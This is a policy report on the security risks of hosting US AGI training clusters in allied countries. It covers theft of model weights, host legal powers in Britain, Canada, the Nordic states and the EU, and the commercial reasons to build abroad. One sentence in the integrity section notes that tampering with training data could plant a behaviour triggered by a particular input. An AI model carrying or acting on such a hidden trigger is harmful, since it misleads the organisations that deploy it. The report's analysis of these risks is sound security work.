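# Security risks of hosting US AGI training compute in allied countries

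## What is placed abroad, and what a host government could do to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies hoping to build it train their models on very large clusters of linked chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. That share may fall, because limited grid capacity, permits and local opposition are slowing construction there while other governments offer land, energy and money. Candidates to host part of the next generation of clusters include Canada, the Nordic states, the United Kingdom and the Gulf monarchies. Two of those monarchies, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, reached agreements on AI data centres with President Trump in May 2025.

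A training cluster abroad is under the host nation's jurisdiction. Whatever the terms of the lease, the host keeps its courts, police, intelligence services and considerable control over the electricity supply. The security debate is about what the host government could do with those powers once the cluster holds some of the most valuable technology in the world.

### Inside a training cluster

A training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips, with their power and cooling, that a developer uses to train or improve a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). *Situational Awareness* (2024), an influential essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, estimates that chips make up roughly half of a cluster's cost. The rest goes to power, buildings, cooling, networking and staff. Nvidia's H100 chip is small enough for a thief to smuggle out, but the Cerebras WSE-3,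 a single chip the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to steal.

The most important information in the building is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. The owner can buy a replacement for a stolen chip but cannot take back stolen weights, and anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The weights are on the premises well before training ends, because developers save a copy at intervals to avoid losing weeks of work to a hardware fault.

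The cluster also holds training data and training code, which contains the developer's methods. Aschenbrenner calls these methods "algorithmic secrets" and thinks they could be worth as much to a rival as a cluster ten to a hundred times larger. He estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result roughly threefold each year, so a rival without them would need about ten times as much computing after two years and a hundred times as much after four. This estimate is rough, and the cluster holds only some of these secrets. Many are in researchers' heads, and Aschenbrenner himself complained that a spy could pick them up at parties in San Francisco.

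How much of this a site contains depends on the work it does. In training, the cluster runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the cluster adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Inference means using the finished weights, which no longer change, to answer users. Companies like to run inference near users to reduce delay, but they can train a model wherever there is power.

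Research experiments are a third kind of work, and they take up more machine time than outsiders tend to assume. People often put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at $100 million, roughly the cost of renting the chips for the months of the final run. Aschenbrenner estimated that the cluster cost about $500 million. He argued that nobody can rent a machine of that size for just three months, and that the developer also needs it for trial experiments, failed runs and other models.

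An inference site needs the weights but not the training data or most of the code. Running experiments at a site exposes the methods, including which ideas did not work. A full training site has all of these. Exporting inference is still unsafe, because it puts the same weights file at risk. Aschenbrenner asks for the same intense security at inference clusters as at training clusters, partly because he expects developers to run automated AI researchers on them. Brookings' scoping paper *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) likewise groups inference for research with training among the facilities most at risk.

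### Territory, ownership and operation

Control of a data centre abroad depends on three separate facts, which the label "American" does not distinguish: whose territory it is on, who owns it, and who operates it, meaning which company or agency runs it day to day.

Suppose a Gulf sovereign wealth fund owns the building, an American cloud company owns and runs the chips, and an AI developer rents them to train a model. A local court order would go to the cloud company, because its staff hold the passwords and control who enters. If the state requisitioned the site, the fund would lose the building and the cloud company would lose its chips. The secrets belong to the developer, which may have no staff on site.

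Who operates a data centre matters because the operator's home government may also have legal authority over it. To estimate how often this could happen, Richardson, Yi and colleagues, in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, compiled a dataset of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. On their measure, US companies operate 48 per cent of the total. The US government can give orders to those companies at home, which many host governments dislike. But the companies are still subject to the host's law, and the two governments' orders may conflict.

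The US government also has less control over a company's data centres abroad than over those at home. US regulators could set minimum domestic standards for access to sensitive data centres, staff screening and equipment vetting. They have no jurisdiction over facilities overseas, as a September 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out. Abroad, the same protections have to come from a contract, a condition of an export licence, or an agreement with the host government.

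### Three harms and three routes

Computer security specialists sort damage to a system into loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and these categories fit an AI cluster well.

The weights and methods stop being secret once somebody copies them. The original stays in place, so the owner may never find out, and no later settlement can undo the copying. A copy is of little use without many chips, but a country that hosts a large cluster has those on its territory.

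Loss of integrity means that someone has tampered with the model or the machines. Someone who can change the training data or the weights could plant a behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular input, and anyone who can reach the hardware could alter the low-level software that runs the chips. The damage spreads beyond the host country because the developer takes the finished model home and installs it in companies and government offices. Brookings lists the corruption of AI systems "on which critical functions depend" among the possible consequences.

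The plainest risk is to availability, since the cluster could stop running or someone else could take control of it. Disabling the cooling, transformers or generators is enough to take a large cluster offline. An owner that keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere still has its model but loses computing capacity and time. A government may not have to act to benefit from hosting the cluster. Data centres are too expensive to move, and Brookings warns that a host could use this as leverage in a diplomatic dispute.

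The share of training capacity abroad matters far more for some of these harms than for others. If a tenth of American capacity were in one country, losing it would be painful but survivable for developers. The share hardly matters for secrecy, because a single site holding the current weights is enough to expose them.

A host government could cause these harms in three ways. The first is legal compulsion, an order under the host's law that obliges the operator to disclose, alter or allow something. The second is physical access, in which the host's intelligence service gets people or devices into the building, with or without the operator's knowledge. The third is open force over the site, through either seizure or denial. Seizure includes requisition, in which a state lawfully takes the use or ownership of private property in an emergency, usually with compensation. Denial makes the cluster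 unusable to its owner without taking it over, for instance by cutting its power.

| | Legal compulsion | Physical access | Seizure or denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy** | The operator must hand over weights, records or encryption keys | Agents copy storage, or read secrets from a chip's power use or emissions | The new holder searches whatever is still on the machines |
| **Integrity** | The operator must change a system or install monitoring | Agents alter hardware, chip software or training data | The new holder retrains the model for its own use |
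| **Availability** | The operator must suspend work | Agents sabotage cooling or power | The state takes the site or cuts its supply |

Some of the combinations are much more likely than others. A host that wants information has good reason to prefer a legal order or espionage, because a legal order can require secrecy and the cluster keeps running. Seizure would become public within hours and would presumably end the supply of American chips, spare parts and software that the seized machines depend on, so it is a poor move in ordinary times. It becomes more attractive if the government believes that whoever has the machines in the next few months will gain a lasting advantage.

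Countries other than the host also pose a threat. A Chinese intelligence officer could bribe a technician in Virginia or in Abu Dhabi, but abroad the host's police guard the perimeter, and its officials decide who gets a visa and how hard to look for spies. A hostile state could also destroy a site without the host's help. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data-centre facilities in the Middle East in March 2026.

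### From "built in America" to conditional hosting

Aschenbrenner stated the best-known version of the objection to foreign hosting in June 2024, when developers were reported to be considering sites in the Middle East. He expected AGI within a few years and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, soon after. On that view, the clusters then being planned were military assets. He was fairly relaxed about making chips abroad, which he compared to having uranium deposits abroad. But he wrote that having the AGI data centre abroad was like building and storing the nuclear weapons themselves there.

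He named three dangers. A host could steal the model weights, perhaps for China, and physical access would make theft easier because an attacker near the hardware can pick up signals that leak from it. A dictatorship could seize the data centres once the race to AGI intensified and build AGI for itself. Even without a seizure, the possibility of one would make the United States dependent on the Middle East again, as it was for oil in the 1970s.

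He is less clear about democratic allies than his reputation suggests. In one sentence he says that the national interest requires the clusters to be built "in America (or close democratic allies)". His closing statement of principles is about control, and requires core AGI infrastructure to be "controlled by America, not some dictator in the Middle East". He drops the exception for allies in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, where he says the clusters must be in the United States and not in "dictatorships that offer easy money". In *IV. The Project* he wants a coalition with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, modelled on the secret wartime pact by which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb, but he still wants the trillions of dollars of cluster construction to happen in the United States. The fairest reading is that he preferred American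 soil, would tolerate a close democracy, and ruled out the Gulf.

Aschenbrenner's argument has gaps. He cites no precedent for a host seizing a data centre and reasons instead from what a government would be tempted to do once AGI looked near. That temptation would be weaker if a lead of months were not decisive. His nuclear comparison is also weaker than he intended, because the United States has kept nuclear bombs in American custody at air bases in allied European countries since the 1950s. That history suggests custody can matter more than location, at least among allies. He also thought American laboratories were already leaking their secrets to China, so by his own account, putting a cluster in Texas would not be enough to make it secure.

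A Brookings paper published two years later, in August 2026, repeats most of his worries: theft and sabotage, foreign legal powers, long-term dependency and physical attack. But it does not draw his conclusion. It argues that none of these risks necessarily makes foreign hosting unacceptable, and that the useful question is which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions, and on what conditions. The answer will depend on whether an American or a foreign company operates the site, what work the site does, and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States.

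Which workloads to place in which country is a better question than whether to build abroad at all, because a company can put customer inference in one country, experiments in another and the main training run at home. The Brookings paper raises this question but does not rank the risks or sort the countries. It leaves both to a series planned for the following nine months, and no later instalment appears to have come out by early December 2026. The project is funded by Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds such data centres.

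The two positions differ on whether anyone can split the work so that no site abroad holds something decisive. If the current weights have to be wherever the serious work is done, Aschenbrenner's objection still holds under the more careful wording.

### Treaty allies and other partners

Canada, the United Kingdom and all five Nordic states belong to NATO. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, and each must help with such action as it thinks necessary. The United States has no treaty of this kind with the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, though American forces operate from the region. The United States named the Emirates a "major defense partner" in 2024, and Trump announced in November 2025 that Saudi Arabia would become a "major non-NATO ally". These titles ease arms sales and military cooperation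 but don't oblige the United States to defend either country.

A missile strike on a cluster in Norway would trigger an existing US defence obligation, while the president would have to decide whether to defend one in Abu Dhabi. In practice, the cluster's presence there might leave the president little choice. Brookings points out that concentrating hard-to-replace training clusters abroad could draw the United States into new commitments to defend them.

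A mutual-defence treaty deals with attacks from outside. The North Atlantic Treaty has no clause that stops a member from serving a secret order on a data-centre operator, watching the building or requisitioning it in an emergency. If an ally is the safer host in these respects, it is because it depends on American protection and would put that at risk, its courts are independent enough for an American owner to sue the government and sometimes win, and its parliament and press may expose an abuse. Canada and Britain also share so much intelligence with the United States that a discovered theft would harm them badly.

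These restraints limit how a host government uses its power but do not remove that power. Brookings cautions that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence systems, which do not always align with American interests. The Gulf monarchies have fewer such restraints. Their rulers' decisions face little independent review, and where a sovereign fund has invested in the cluster, the same government may be its landlord, part-owner and regulator.

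## Why build abroad: power, speed and local opposition

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so companies have more reason to care about how soon they can switch the chips on than about energy prices. Cheap energy is nonetheless a common argument for putting training clusters in Canada or the Nordic countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates what the same data centre would be worth in ten countries. These include the United States, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, Canada and Finland, but not Norway, Sweden or Saudi Arabia.

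### The value of a year

The imaginary site draws 100 megawatts, runs Nvidia's GB200 chips and belongs to a large cloud company that pays for it out of profits. For each country, the model estimates the costs of building, power, staff and tax, and when the site would start operating. It assumes that the owner can initially rent out a GB200 for about $10 an hour, keeps the chips busy 70 per cent of the time and replaces them every four years. It then adds up twelve years of cash flow and the business's estimated value at the end, discounting future money by about 6 per cent a year. For a US site the total, which the paper calls life-cycle value, is roughly $10 billion.

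A delay takes more off that total than any other change in costs or taxes the paper tried:

| Change to the US site | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| A hot climate instead of a cool one like Finland's | $60 million |

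The last row weakens the case for Nordic sites, because a cold climate is worth only about as much as opening one month sooner. Power prices have a limited effect because computer equipment makes up 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of construction and sells for similar prices everywhere. In the model's main case, electricity costs a US site less than 5 per cent of its revenue.

The paper puts the cost of a one-year delay at about $550 million, although the site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, because most of that revenue is postponed rather than lost. Delaying $10 billion by one year at a 6 per cent discount rate costs about $570 million, which accounts for almost the whole estimate. The result therefore depends heavily on the discount rate and has little to do with AI in particular. A frontier developer could lose far more from a year's delay, because its rivals would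 spend that year training better models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention this effect, but the rental income in their model does not capture it.

The estimated time from project approval to the first running chips is 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude the search for land and the earliest permits. The American figure assumes a welcoming state such as Texas, and is the average of 18 months for a site that starts on its own gas turbines and 30 months for one that waits for the grid.

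The US estimate has the best evidence. Twenty US projects took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power, and the paper added five months to each because queues are growing. The estimates for other countries draw on fewer cases. The UAE estimate relies largely on one project, OpenAI's Stargate UAE, so it is weak evidence that the UAE can build two months faster than the United States.

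### Where the allies rank

In the main case, the United Arab Emirates ranks first, with a site worth 3.5 per cent more than the American one, and the United States ranks second. Canada and Finland overtake the United States only if American projects are delayed by a year while theirs stay on schedule. The United States then falls to fifth, behind India as well. On these figures, a company that can get a typical site in Texas has no commercial reason to accept any extra security risk in Canada or Finland.

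Britain's position is weaker. A British site takes ten months longer than an American one, and industrial electricity costs about three times as much. Costs in the model rise almost linearly with the price of power, so paying the British price would reduce the value of the American site by roughly $880 million, not counting the longer wait.

National averages can mislead a company that has already used up its best options. Some new data centres in Northern Virginia wait up to seven years for a grid connection, and a Finnish site with power available now would be a much better buy than one of those. The commercial case for building in an allied country is therefore strongest for sites that have a connection ready.

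The modelled site is also far too small for frontier training. The largest data centres reached 100 megawatts in mid-2024, and by March 2026 the largest drew about one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), the output of a typical nuclear power plant. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists two larger sites under construction in Texas: Stargate Frontier, at 1,820 megawatts, and Nexus Hubbard, at 6,400 megawatts and meant mostly for Anthropic.

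Phillips-Robins and colleagues think their financial results hold at one gigawatt, because most costs grow in proportion to the number of chips. The build times are less likely to hold. On-site turbines work well for a few hundred megawatts but are less able to supply several gigawatts, so a very large site depends more on the grid. That would slow construction in the United States, which builds quickly in large part because of on-site gas, and in any ally with a small or congested grid.

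### How much risk a company would accept

Suppose a company can open a site abroad one year sooner than at home, and the two sites are otherwise equal. The foreign site is worth $10 billion and the late American one $9.45 billion. Now add a probability *p* that the company loses the whole foreign site soon after it opens, without compensation. The expected value of going abroad is (1 − *p*) × $10 billion, which equals $9.45 billion when

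*p* = 550 / 10,000 = 5.5 per cent.

A risk of total loss above 5.5 per cent over twelve years, or a little under half a per cent a year, would outweigh the gain. The company could tolerate somewhat more risk if the loss might come late, after the site had earned much of its value, or if insurance covered part of it. It should tolerate less if building abroad saves less time. Opening three months sooner is worth $178 million, which justifies a risk of only 1.8 per cent.

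Most people would probably put the chance of Canada or Finland seizing an American data centre well below 5.5 per cent. If building there saved a year, the company would probably do it, and considering only its own costs and benefits, it would be right to. The risk of war makes the same decision riskier in the Gulf.

This calculation covers only the loss of the site. If a spy copies the model weights, the data centre keeps running and earning revenue for its owner. The company might lose some customers to whoever runs the copy, but much of the damage would fall on other people. Brookings expects a theft to speed up America's rivals, especially China, and warns that ordinary commercial decisions about where to build do not account for such risks.

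A hypothetical example shows how far a company's interest can diverge from everyone else's. Suppose moving a cluster abroad adds one percentage point to the chance of theft, and a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $100 billion. The company weighs an expected loss of $20 million against a gain of $550 million, and builds abroad. The expected loss to everyone else is $1 billion, nearly twice the company's gain. That loss would be much smaller if a stolen model went out of date within months, and larger if AGI arrived soon.

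Faster construction can also benefit the public in ways that don't affect the company's profits. The Carnegie paper's case for a coalition of democracies rests partly on the belief that faster construction in allied countries would help keep China behind. A government deciding whether to allow a foreign cluster would have to estimate both effects itself, because the company has little reason to consider either.

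### Queues and bans at home

The commercial case for building in Canada and Finland depends on American projects being delayed. They might be for two reasons, the first of which is the wait for a grid connection. A new data centre typically waits one to three years in the United States, five to seven in the United Kingdom and up to seven in Germany, according to figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected, mostly from the International Energy Agency. Large transformers, which grid companies need for new connections, take more than two years to arrive in North America, compared with one year before the pandemic.

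Developers have avoided much of this by generating their own power, and they expect to do so at about 30 per cent of planned US data centres. According to the paper, American build times would be closer to Germany's without on-site power. This option is getting harder to use because GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028.

The other reason is local opposition, which grew quickly in 2026. In July New York became the first state to stop new large data centres (over 50 megawatts) while officials study their effects. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) counted fourteen state legislatures with bills to restrict construction. On 3 November voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, 21 of them in Ohio. In an exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76 per cent of voters said they would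 oppose a new data centre in their community.

Local bans on data centres have so far caused few delays. An audit by SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chips and data centres, found about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in areas with a ban, of which only 2.3 gigawatts were likely to be late (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, October). Many projects already had the permits they needed, or would not need them until the ban had expired. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to open across the US in 2027.

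The audit left out a statewide freeze in Texas, which could matter more. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, also for SemiAnalysis, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) expected Texas to supply close to 30 per cent of the capacity the United States adds in 2028. Governor Greg Abbott stopped environmental permits for data centres on 21 September. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature had passed protections for residents, and she won the election. Just before the vote, Barkin and colleagues calculated that the freeze would last between eight months and nearly a year if Hinojosa continued it. That is close to the one-year delay that would put Canada and Finland ahead.

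The freeze ended sooner than that. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reported that Texas was issuing permits again by 16 November. Hinojosa takes office in January 2027 and could impose a new freeze. It would last a little over four months if it ended with the legislative session on 31 May, or seven to eight months if it continued until new laws took effect in late summer. Developers have also had a few weeks to collect permits in the meantime. A Texas freeze alone is therefore unlikely to delay the typical American project by a full year.

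Several states acting together could restrict much of the data centre capacity planned in the US. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine want a pause, and Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned US capacity. Sites due in 2027 are fairly safe from new restrictions, since builders have already started on about three-quarters of that capacity in the twenty largest states. Construction has not started on most of the capacity due in 2028, so companies planning clusters for that year and later have the strongest reason to look abroad.

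### What the allies have to offer

American companies that look abroad will find little large-scale capacity in Europe. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. The European Union, which includes Sweden and Finland, plans up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 AI chips each, but construction had not begun by June 2026. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about that many chips in December 2025.

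A 720-megawatt site is planned in Northumberland, in Britain. According to its planning documents, it will start operating in 2030 and reach full size in 2036, nine years after the start of the project. The first phase of Stargate UAE, which is twice that size, is due to be finished in about two and a half years. The British government hopes its "AI Growth Zones", which offer cheaper electricity and quicker planning approval, will cut the wait for a grid connection by up to five years.

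The Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and Finnish governments have offered various combinations of lightly taxed energy, quick permits and spending on the grid. Finland has gone furthest in removing delays, by processing different permits at the same time. Its wind farms also produce spare power, although a shortage of transmission lines limits where data centres can use it. In early 2026, the French developer Mistral invested in Swedish AI data centres as part of a programme worth billions that also covers France. That capacity belongs to a European competitor, so it does little to relieve a shortage in the United States. Canada's main attraction is hydroelectric power.

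The slow start gives the United States some bargaining power over security. Until construction begins, an American company can still take its chips elsewhere if the host refuses the security conditions.

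## What a host government can order the operator to do

In peacetime, a host government can order the operator of a data centre to hand over particular information, or to build and maintain the technical means of obeying later orders. Britain, Canada and the Nordic countries all have such powers, but their parliaments wrote them for telephone networks, messaging apps and suspects' computers. No published case applies any of them to model weights or training code. Their reach therefore depends on whether the wording of each law covers the kind of company that runs a training cluster and the kind of information stored there.

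### United Kingdom

Britain's main law in this area is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Under Part 9, a minister (in practice the Home Secretary) can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which obliges the company to maintain the ability to help with future warrants. The notice can require the company to provide facilities or to remove encryption it applied itself. The minister must first consult the company, weigh the cost and feasibility, and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve the decision. The company must comply, and may not tell anyone that the notice exists without the minister's permission. A notice lasts two years, and the minister can renew it with a Commissioner's approval.

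The notice itself does not give anyone the right to take data. For that, the authorities need further authorisation, usually a warrant, and what they can take depends heavily on the type of warrant. Interception warrants cover communications, so they suit an email service but not a training cluster. Model weights are a stored file that nobody has sent to anyone, and most of the traffic inside the cluster is numbers passing between chips.

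An equipment-interference warrant is a much closer fit because it authorises an agency to interfere with computers to obtain communications, data about the equipment or any other information, which plainly includes weights and training code. It can cover one organisation's equipment or everything at one location. A minister issues these warrants to the intelligence services, again with a Judicial Commissioner's approval, for reasons of national security, serious crime, or economic well-being where that bears on national security. A telecommunications operator must take every reasonably practicable step to help and must keep the warrant secret. An operator that ignored an earlier capability notice cannot claim that a step is impracticable on the ground that it lacks the capability the notice required.

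These duties fall on "telecommunications operators", and nobody has tested in public whether the operator of a training cluster is one. The Act's definition covers anyone who controls a system in Britain for transmitting communications, including signals between machines, so a cluster with a fibre link to the outside world probably qualifies even if the public never uses it.

Small operators may escape part of the regime. In their original form, *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* do not let ministers impose interception or equipment-interference obligations on an operator that serves 10,000 people or fewer. The limit applies to everyone the operator serves, not just the users of one site, so a large cloud company easily exceeds it. A company set up to run a single cluster for one AI developer might have only one customer. It could still receive a warrant, and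 ministers could remove the exemption by changing the regulations.

Ministers can also issue a national security notice, which is a vaguer power. A notice can require an operator in the United Kingdom to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary for national security, including providing services that help an intelligence agency to work "more securely or more effectively". The minister may not use it mainly to obtain something that needs a warrant, so it is poorly suited to taking weights. It could plausibly oblige an operator to give an agency computing time or space in the building. British law treats whatever the operator does under the notice as lawful. That would probably defeat a customer's claim for breach of contract in a British court, but it would not bind an American court.

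Putting a cluster in Britain makes these powers easier to enforce. A minister can send a capability notice to a company abroad, but British courts cannot enforce it there if it relates to equipment interference. If the company is in the United Kingdom, the minister can seek an injunction to enforce any capability notice. A developer with no British presence is therefore harder to compel than the firm that runs its machines in Britain, which is a reason to keep the encryption keys in the United States. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but they are exposed during training because ordinary chips need them unencrypted in memory.

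### The dispute over Apple's backups

The best evidence of how an ally uses such powers comes from a dispute about Apple's cloud storage. Apple's Advanced Data Protection option encrypts a customer's iCloud backups with keys that Apple does not hold. In January 2025 the UK Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice. According to the digital rights group EFF (2025), this forced Apple either to build a way in or to block the option for British users, and Apple chose to withdraw it. The order may have covered everything that users store on iCloud, as described in a legal document reported on by Computer Weekly. However, the document relied on "assumed facts", which a court accepts for the sake of argument, so it does not prove what the order contained.

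The Trump administration objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. The *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office issued a second order within weeks, this time limited to British users. The newspaper's British sources said the US government was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it.

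Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Tribunal dismissed its first claim after circumstances changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. The Home Secretary argued that even confirming the existence of a notice would damage national security. On 19 November, the Tribunal rejected that argument and confirmed that Apple had received one (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). It has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Legal academics Keenan and Basri (2026) write in *The Ticker Tape* that this is the first time a court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

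The secrecy rule would be a serious problem for an AI developer that rents its cluster, because the notice goes to the operator. A cloud company could be under an order that affects its customer's weights and be forbidden to tell the customer. It might also be barred from telling its own government. Two members of Congress wrote to the Tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US vice-president, the attorney general and their staff, but had forbidden it to give Congress further details.

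Apple could also refuse by withdrawing one feature in one country, a loss it could tolerate. To refuse, the operator of a training cluster might have to delete the weights and stop work, and the law may not allow that. A company can ask the minister to review a notice. During the review it need not comply, but it must not make changes that would reduce its ability to help with warrants. Whether deleting a customer's weights would break this rule is untested.

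Britain's dispute with Apple shows that a close ally will secretly order an American company to weaken its security, and will try again after Washington objects. It does not show that Britain would use its powers to take an American company's technology. The Home Office reportedly wanted customers' data for its intelligence agencies, and nothing in the public record suggests it was interested in Apple's own designs.

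### Canada

Canadian police can ask a judge for a production order, which requires a company to hand over documents or data that are likely to be evidence of a crime. A judge can also require the company to keep the order secret. Model weights count as data, so an order could cover them if they were evidence. Police investigating a cyberattack, for example, might want a copy of the model used in the attack. Because the data must be evidence of a crime, a government that simply wants the technology would have few opportunities to use these orders.

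The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) can seek warrants and production orders on wider grounds. A Federal Court judge hears the application in private, without the company present. Besides investigating threats to Canada, CSIS may help the defence and foreign ministers collect intelligence, within Canada, on the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign states and foreign persons. An American AI developer is a foreign person, and on a literal reading its training methods are among its capabilities. Companies incorporated in Canada are not permitted targets of this collection, so a developer's Canadian subsidiary would have some protection that its American parent lacks. No public case has tested either point.

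A company that receives a CSIS production order can ask a judge to revoke it, and does not have to hand anything over until the judge decides. This is a valuable safeguard for an owner of model weights.

Parliament is close to adding to these powers. In June, the House of Commons of Canada passed *Bill C-22* (2026), which deals with "lawful access", the usual Canadian term for the state's legal access to private data. The Senate approved it with amendments on 3 December, by 58 votes to 6. In early December the bill was not yet law because the House still had to consider those amendments.

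Under the bill, officers searching a computer system with a warrant could use any computer in the building to search data "contained in or available to" that system. If a cluster in Quebec can open files on the developer's servers in California, those files may be "available to" it, though a Canadian court might read the phrase more narrowly. Police would normally have to give the system's owner a copy of the warrant authorizing them to examine the data, but a judge could postpone this by up to three years at a time.

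The bill's more controversial part would let the Minister of Public Safety order an "electronic service provider" to build and maintain the means of giving access to authorities who have a legal right to it. This power resembles a British capability notice but fits a training cluster better. A provider is anyone doing business in Canada whose service involves activities such as creating, storing or processing electronic information. The law firm Fasken (2026) describes the definitions as "broadly drafted", and they would very likely cover a company that rents out AI chips.

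Each order could last up to two years. The Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official who reviews certain security decisions, would have to approve it, and the provider could challenge it in the Federal Court. As in Britain, the provider could not disclose the order's existence without permission.

The Government of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2026) points out that this part creates no new right to obtain information. Police and CSIS would still need a warrant or order under existing law. This fairly answers the charge that the minister could demand the weights. But a permanent access tool is a security risk, because a spy who gained control of it could use it too.

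As a safeguard against this, the bill exempts a provider from complying if doing so would create a "systemic vulnerability", broadly a credible risk that someone without authority could reach protected information. The definition excludes risks that affect only people under a warrant. Michael Geist, a law professor in Ottawa, argues that this exclusion leaves room to order companies to build access into their systems (*Three Fixes for Lawful Access*, 2026). The Senate kept the exclusion but extended the definition to cover the alteration of data (Geist, *Doubling Down on Metadata*, 2026). This change is useful to AI developers because an intruder who can alter data can tamper with a model as well as copy it.

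Encryption is a more dependable defence. The bill would not require a provider to decrypt data that a customer has encrypted, unless the provider supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to reverse it. A developer that encrypts its own stored weights and does not give the cloud company the keys would benefit from this rule. Senators voted 49 to 13 against a broader protection that would have barred any order to decrypt information or weaken encryption (Geist, *I Obviously Believe It Can*, 2026).

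Some of the bill's other protections would do little for a developer because they exist to protect privacy. For instance, when officials test access equipment, the test must not give them access to personal information. Model weights and training code are not personal information in any ordinary sense.

### The Nordic countries

The best-known intelligence laws in Sweden, Norway and Finland let the state collect electronic traffic that crosses the national border by cable, and require network companies to make that traffic available.

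| | Law | Who authorises collection or searches | Main overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sweden** | Signals intelligence act, 2008 | Defence Intelligence Court | Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate |
| **Norway** | Intelligence Service Act, 2020 | Oslo District Court | A committee elected by parliament |
| **Finland** | Civilian and military intelligence acts, 2019 | Helsinki District Court | Intelligence Ombudsman |

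These powers are poorly suited to obtaining weights from a training cluster. The weights stay mostly on machines inside the country and cross a border only when the developer copies them home or to another site. A competent developer would encrypt that transfer, so the agency would collect a file it could not read. The cable laws do not oblige a data-centre operator to search its storage and hand over what it finds. They also allow collection only for listed purposes, mostly foreign threats and foreign policy, though a government could argue that another country's AGI project qualifies.

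Police in all three countries can seize stored data as evidence of a crime, as they can in Canada. The three countries' intelligence services may also hack computers or copy data in secret, but this depends more on covert access than on orders to the operator. The Nordic cable laws give a government the weakest legal claim to the model weights of any allied laws considered here.

### The EU AI Act

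The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is unusual in being written with AI models in mind. It gives the European Commission the power to investigate general-purpose models, meaning those that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission can demand documents from a model's developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the Commission is investigating serious risks, it can evaluate the model and require access to it "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.) These powers took effect in August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

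The text clearly allows the Commission to demand source code, which could include training code. No one has tested whether "further appropriate technical means" includes a copy of the weights. The Commission could do most safety testing through an interface, without the weights, so a developer would have a strong argument that demanding them was disproportionate. Officials must protect trade secrets, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions. Unlike Britain, the EU has no rule that forbids the developer to reveal the demand.

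The Act has little bearing on where to build, because its duties apply when a developer puts a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. A company that sells a model in France has to answer the Commission even if it trained the model in Texas. The Act exempts research and development before release, so a company that trains a model in Finland and never releases it in the EU largely does not have to answer.

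Norway and Iceland are outside the EU but belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends much EU law to them. The Act will apply there only after a joint committee adds it to the EEA agreement and the two countries give it effect in national law. In June 2025, Norway's government published a draft law to do this. Under the usual EEA arrangement, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, rather than the Commission, enforces rules against companies in these countries. An American developer that sells in the EU would still have to answer to the Commission if its site were in Norway. Britain and Canada are in neither the EU nor the EEA.

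### One operator, two governments

An American operator abroad is subject to both American law and the host's, because international law recognises a state's authority over its nationals, including companies, wherever they act. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 relies on this principle. It requires American communications and cloud companies to hand over data they control when they receive a valid US order, even if the data is stored abroad.

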